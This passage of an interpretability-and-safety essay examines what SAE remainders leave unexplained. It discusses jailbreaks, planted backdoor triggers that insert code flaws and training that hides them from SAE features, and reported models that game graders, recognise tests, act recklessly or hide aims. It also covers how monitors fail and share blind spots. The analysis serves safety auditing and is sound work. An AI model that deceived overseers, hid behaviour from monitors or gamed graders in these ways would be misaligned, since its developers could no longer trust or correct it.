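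They combined the reconstruction error and the activity of unusual features into one score. When half the words contained typos, the average score rose from 528 to 569, but this doesn't show how much the error alone increased. The split between error and unusual features probably also depends on the SAE. Theirs could activate any number of features, but a TopK SAE has a fixed limit, so it would presumably leave more of the unfamiliar material in the remainder.

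Jailbreaks seem to have a similar effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks had more active features at the end of the prompt than failed ones. Of the 100 features most associated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. Some difference was inevitable, because the researchers chose these features for their association with success. The result still fits what Ameisen and colleagues found with a disguised malware request, where error nodes hid why Claude refused.

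A large remainder can therefore serve as a warning. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) adapted SAEs to groups of similar safe prompts and flagged any prompt that left an unusually large remainder. This method needs no examples of unsafe prompts, so it could in principle catch a new kind of attack. Its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across six models, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on unsafe examples. A standard measure of distance from safe activations, which doesn't use an SAE, scored 0.76 to 0.91. The size of the remainder contains some information about danger, but little more than simpler measures do. We also can't expect it to reveal a harmful behaviour whose trigger looks like ordinary text.

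### Why frequent behaviour should be easier to see

The same arithmetic is more reassuring about behaviour that comes up often. In a dictionary of 65,000 features that explains 90% of the variance, the average feature contributes about 0.0014 percentage points. A feature active on one token in 100, with the same 10% share as before, contributes 0.1 points, about 70 times as much. Training an SAE on suitable text strongly favours learning such a feature. A feature active on one token in a million contributes less than a hundredth of the average.

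Much dangerous behaviour would also need common abilities. A model that secretly sabotages software has to understand the code, choose a flaw to introduce and write a plausible explanation for its changes. It presumably uses many of the same features for honest programming, so an auditor would see at least part of the sabotage.

Some experiments do find important behaviour in named features despite a sizeable remainder. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and removed a direction that distinguishes true from false statements. This changed 18.1% of the answers. Removing 16 SAE features instead changed 12.1%, and another set of 16, chosen with more attention to how active each feature was, changed 17.6%. The SAE left about 21% of the activation unexplained, yet a few of its features had almost as much effect as the whole direction. (They may not have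 changed the same answers, and nearly all the changes in a sample for the 12.1% set were from "true" to "false", so removing them did not make the model more honest.)

Refusal also often involves recognisable features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces the refusal direction to interpretable features in earlier layers that help cause it. With their improved crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found several refusal features, which respond to different reasons for refusing.

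This is a good reason to expect that a dictionary trained on relevant text will reveal much of a frequent behaviour. It is a weaker reason to expect the dictionary to reveal the decision to misbehave. The features for writing code may look the same whether the model is being helpful or planting a flaw, and the difference could depend on a weak signal in the remainder. A model could also do serious harm by deciding just once to copy a password. As the refusal study shows, even a common behaviour can lack a clear feature if the SAE's training text rarely contained it.

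### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by planting behaviours themselves, so that they know what to look for.

1. Train several copies of a model to misbehave after a particular trigger, for example by inserting a security flaw into code. Vary how often the trigger appears. For some copies, also penalise any difference that the trigger makes to the features of an existing SAE.
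2. Train a new SAE for each copy on ordinary text without the trigger, since a real auditor wouldn't know it. For the penalised copies, test the existing SAE as well.
3. Run pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger. Exchange their remainders at every layer while keeping their reconstructions fixed, and see whether the model misbehaves.

| Reconstruction | Remainder | If the model misbehaves |
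|---|---|---|
| With trigger | Without trigger | The named features are enough to cause the behaviour |
| Without trigger | With trigger | The remainder is enough to cause it |

If the model misbehaves only when both the explained part and the remainder come from the prompt with the trigger, the behaviour depends on both. Exchanging remainders between two prompts without the trigger would show how much damage the exchange itself does.

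Probes could then test whether each part predicts what the model will do, which is better than testing whether the part matches a human label such as "harmful". A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested a similar test for refusals, because a model's concept of harm may differ from a benchmark's.

If the behaviour followed the reconstruction even in the penalised copies, a small remainder would be much more reassuring. If the penalty moved the behaviour into the remainder without noticeably raising the FVU, auditors would know that training can hide something dangerous from the usual measure.

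## Which safety claims survive a large remainder

How much a remainder matters depends on the safety claim. A developer can correctly say that a direction in activation space changes a model's behavior in tests, even if most of the activation is unexplained. A developer who says that the model has no hidden aim also needs to know what the unexplained part can do.

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
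|---|---|---|
| Changing a representation changes behaviour | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against test recognition raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8% | An experiment on the original model with the remainder left in place |
| A named mechanism produced one output | A circuit diagram of why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised malware request | The share of influence that comes from error nodes |
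| A monitor catches a behaviour | Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests | Rates of hits and false alarms, including on new kinds of cases |
| The model has no hidden aim | Anthropic's claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment it doesn't know about | A bound on what the remainder can do |
| A number is guaranteed | A small transformer picks the largest of four numbers at least 95.3% of the time | A proof |

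### Claims about a representation or a mechanism

Steering adds a multiple of some vector v to an activation:

x + αv = SAE(x) + r(x) + αv

Comparing a model with and without steering is fair when both runs include the same remainder r(x). If a researcher instead compares a steered reconstruction with the normal model, the difference also includes the effect of deleting r(x). Suppose a model misbehaves on 0% of prompts normally, 5% when it runs on reconstructions, and 8% when it runs on steered reconstructions. Steering adds only 3 of the 8 percentage points, and deleting the remainder adds the other 5.

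The experiment shows that v has an effect but not what v represents. Stepping the same distance along the difference between two unrelated activations is again a useful control.

Developers also make claims of this kind without describing an intervention. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An active feature for wrongdoing would be some evidence of that awareness, but such a feature might also be active when a model reads a crime novel. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the reckless actions become more or less common would show whether the feature affects what the model does.

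Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, lists features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find which features mattered for a given output, and it used similar methods for Claude Opus 4.7.

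The same gradients can show how much the remainder matters. If m is the score of the output and ∇m is its gradient with respect to the activation, a feature with strength f and direction d has an estimated contribution of f(d · ∇m). The remainder's contribution is

r(x) · ∇m

Computing the remainder's contribution takes one extra multiplication of two vectors. Suppose the strongest feature contributes 0.2, all the active features together contribute 0.6, and the remainder contributes 0.9. A report that listed only the top features would then be misleading about why the model acted as it did, even if every label were correct. Gradients only estimate the effect of small changes, so an important result still needs a direct experiment.

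A claim that a mechanism produced one particular output depends even more on this comparison. For example, the diagram for the malware request could support the claim that refusal features were active, but not an account of how the model recognised the request.

When a model chooses between two actions, researchers should also report which action the error nodes make more likely, since even a small share of the influence can determine the choice.

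### Claims about a monitor

A probe reads the whole activation, including whatever an SAE would leave out, so a developer can use one without first explaining the remainder. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests ranked prompts almost perfectly. But to use a probe as a monitor, a developer must also choose a score above which it raises an alarm, then measure how often it catches harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones.

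Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, it catches 99 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. The monitor could still help choose which conversations a slower and more expensive check should examine, but an alarm would be a poor reason to ban a user.

These rates matter just as much when a developer uses internal signals to estimate how common a behaviour is. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Mythos 5 reports that in about 24% of training episodes, in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk, the model was aware that it was being graded. It almost never said so, and the awareness showed up only through interpretability tools. If the tools detect a fraction h of the true cases and wrongly flag a fraction f of the others, the true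 rate p follows from

0.24 = h·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (0.24 − f) / (h − f)

With h = 80% and f = 5%, the true rate is 25%, close to the reported figure. The true rate is 47% with h = 50% and f = 1%, and 6% with h = 90% and f = 20%. The finding that the model is aware of grading without saying so is therefore more secure than the reported percentage.

Researchers can measure the hit rate only on cases where they already know the answer. If a monitor catches 300 out of 300 independent test attacks, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind, because a monitor that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't cover attacks that work differently. Only tests on kinds of attack that the developers kept out of training give much evidence about those.

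### Claims that nothing is hidden

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic hid an aim in a model to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, even where the grading was flawed. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using methods that included SAEs and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the aim.

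The exercise is good evidence that auditors can discover a hidden aim with incomplete tools. It doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals. It also provides little evidence of how often such audits would succeed. The teams all studied the same model, and even three successes on three separate models would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 37%.

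Finding an aim is also easier than showing that there isn't one. To rule out a hidden aim in the remainder, an auditor would need a limit on how much the remainder can change the model's choices. Suppose the model scores a safe action 5 points above a dangerous one, and moving the activation by 1 unit can change this gap by at most 1 point. If a typical activation has a length of 100 and the remainder holds 10% of its squared length, the remainder is about 32 units long. It could then change the gap by up to about 32 points, when a change of just over 5 would reverse the choice.

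A remainder of length 32 in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions would typically change the margin by only about 32/√4,096 = 0.5. So the model is safe if the remainder is like random noise, but not if training has pointed it in a harmful direction. To guarantee the safe choice without assuming anything about direction, the auditor would have to reduce the remainder's length to less than 5, or 0.25% of the total squared length. That bound would also have to hold on every input, including untested ones, and nobody has such a bound for a large language model.

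A numerical guarantee is harder still because it requires a proof like those Gross and colleagues produced for tiny transformers. Tests can support a number without guaranteeing it. About 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support a claim of 99.9% reliability, but only for situations drawn from the same source as the trials.

### Anthropic's risk report

Developers rarely claim certainty about hidden aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers, which include Mythos 5. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and pervasive misalignment is the kind that doesn't depend on a particular context. The claim rests on four supporting ones:

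- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour.

None of the four supports is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion has to come from combining them, and its strength depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of the four results is four times as likely for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. If the results are independent, the odds that the model is aligned become 4⁴ = 256 to 1, which leaves about a 0.4% probability that it is misaligned. But if a misaligned model that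 passed one check would pass all the others for the same reason, the four results count as one, and the probability of misalignment is 20%.

Besides this claim, the report argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit some of the harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, calls this the most formal of the report's three threat models. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A rarely triggered behaviour hidden in the remainder would be an example of this context-specific misalignment.

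Ordinary observation has also changed Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August report for the reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card for those models also presented its alignment risk assessment as an update. An error in the August argument could therefore affect the ratings of several later models.

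### What METR's reviewers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe enabled by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so it might have missed more. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

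That last piece of evidence doesn't depend on interpretability. Weeks of public use test the whole model, including the remainder, in far more situations than a test suite does. But a model that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave would also get through those weeks without an incident.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the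 public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety argument based on limited capabilities can hold even when the remainder is large. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan, it poses no danger through that plan, whatever its unexplained activity contains. This assumes that the model isn't hiding its abilities in the tests. The argument weakens as models become more capable, and what the remainder contains then matters more.

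Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though the reviewers made no redactions and did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a report can check its reasoning, but they can't rerun an SAE or measure its remainder, so they depend on the developer to report the remainder.

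### Whether interpretability can reliably find deception

Some researchers hope that looking inside models will eventually provide stronger assurance than testing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Testing alone can only discover jailbreaks one at a time.

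Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda rejected this argument in a personal post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either, because superposition and the errors in current tools prevent confident conclusions. He doubts that either approach will make safeguards for a superintelligent system highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

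Nanda is less sure about what AIs might achieve as researchers. He imagines them quickly doing thousands of years of interpretability work in a data centre, which might include inspecting every SAE feature in detail. But even inspecting every feature perfectly would cover only the explained part of the model. The AIs would also need better decompositions, or a way to limit what the remainder can do.

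In the discussion of Nanda's post, one commenter proposed a way around the problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might hide, so the remainder would no longer be a gap in the evidence. This works only if the part left running is still useful, and current replacement models are far from that.

Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A further reply was that reconstructions can carry unnoticed information in the exact strengths of features, or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. In a dictionary of 65,000 features with 50 active, which features are active can carry at most about 585 bits. If later layers can distinguish 100 levels of strength for each active feature, the strengths can carry about 330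 more. A list of active features omits the strengths, so deleting the remainder wouldn't guarantee that researchers understand everything that is left.

A more optimistic commenter argued that researchers don't need to find every deceptive mechanism. As AI systems help to build their successors, deception should tend either to grow or to shrink from one generation to the next, and researchers only need interpretability to show which. Measuring this trend is easier than showing that a model has no deceptive mechanisms, but the tool has to stay equally sensitive across generations. If 10% of each generation's answers are deceptive and the tool's hit rate falls from 80% to 40%, the measured rate of deception falls from 8% to 4% while the true rate stays the same. The hit rate could easily fall if newer models represent deception in ways the old tool doesn't capture.

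The most sceptical position predates this debate. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable counterexample, although it needed only a simple steering vector, not an SAE.

### Several imperfect layers

Nanda still wants interpretability as one part of a portfolio because it can provide "de-correlated signal", meaning evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. For example, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may still have an internal sign of that recognition. One AI control researcher warned in reply to the post that future models may do more of their reasoning in vectors instead of text. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would then miss much of it, but a probe might not.

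The argument for layering is strongest when the layers fail on different cases. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, only 0.1% of those actions get past all three. This holds even if none of the monitors explains the whole model, and a model would have to evade all three to avoid detection. A developer who refused to use any method with a large remainder would lose this benefit and still rely on tests that have gaps of their own.

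Now suppose that none of the monitors can detect a certain 5% of actions, which make up half of what each one misses. Each monitor still misses 10% when tested alone, but all three together miss slightly more than 5%, about 50 times as many as before. A fourth monitor that also misses those actions would hardly help.

There are several reasons to expect shared blind spots. Developers may build a probe, an SAE and a behavioural test from similar examples of misconduct, so that all three miss the same unfamiliar kind. Developers make the problem worse if they adjust a model's training until none of these checks flags a problem. AI systems also now do much of the checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in that card come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's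 August report includes a review by Claude of its risk assessment.

Even an impartial grader can overlook the same things as the model it grades. Favouritism doesn't seem to be the main problem, since *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that knowing a transcript came from Claude changed Mythos Preview's ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Developers can measure part of this overlap by planting misbehaviour and counting the cases that several methods all miss. Two independent monitors that each miss 100 of 1,000 planted cases should miss about 10 of the same cases. If they miss 60 of the same cases, the second monitor adds much less than its own hit rate suggests. The test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to plant, so it gives a minimum for the shared blind spot.

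### What to disclose about a remainder

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A common format for reporting remainders wouldn't solve these problems, but it would let a reviewer see which of a developer's claims depend on the unexplained part.

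A developer that cites an SAE, a transcoder or a similar tool as evidence of safety should disclose:

- **The tool and the model version.** This includes the layer, the number of features, how many are active, and the text used for training. If the developer trained the tool on an earlier snapshot of the model, it should measure the remainder again on the version it releases.
- **The remainder on the relevant text.** An average over web pages says little about a claim that concerns jailbreaks or sabotage. The developer should also give the largest errors on single tokens, and the error outside any direction that dominates the variance.
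- **The remainder's effect on the behaviour in question.** For a circuit diagram, this is the share of influence from error nodes. For a list of important features, it is the remainder's own estimated contribution to the same output.
- **Results with the remainder present and absent.** If a finding appears only when the model runs on reconstructions, it may not apply to the model people use.
- **Hits, misses and false alarms on planted cases.** Some of these should be of a kind that played no part in building the tool, and the developer should say how many cases every method missed.
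- **Any training that followed an alarm.** If developers changed the model until a probe stopped reacting, the probe's later silence is much weaker evidence.
- **The claim that depends on the tool.** A reader should be able to tell whether the overall risk rating would change if the interpretability evidence turned out to be worthless.

Most of these figures take little work to produce once the tool exists. The planted cases take much more, because someone has to train the misbehaving models and keep their details from the auditors. Publishing the exact cases that a monitor misses could help people evade it. In that case the developer can publish the rates and show the cases to outside reviewers in confidence, much as Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report in March.
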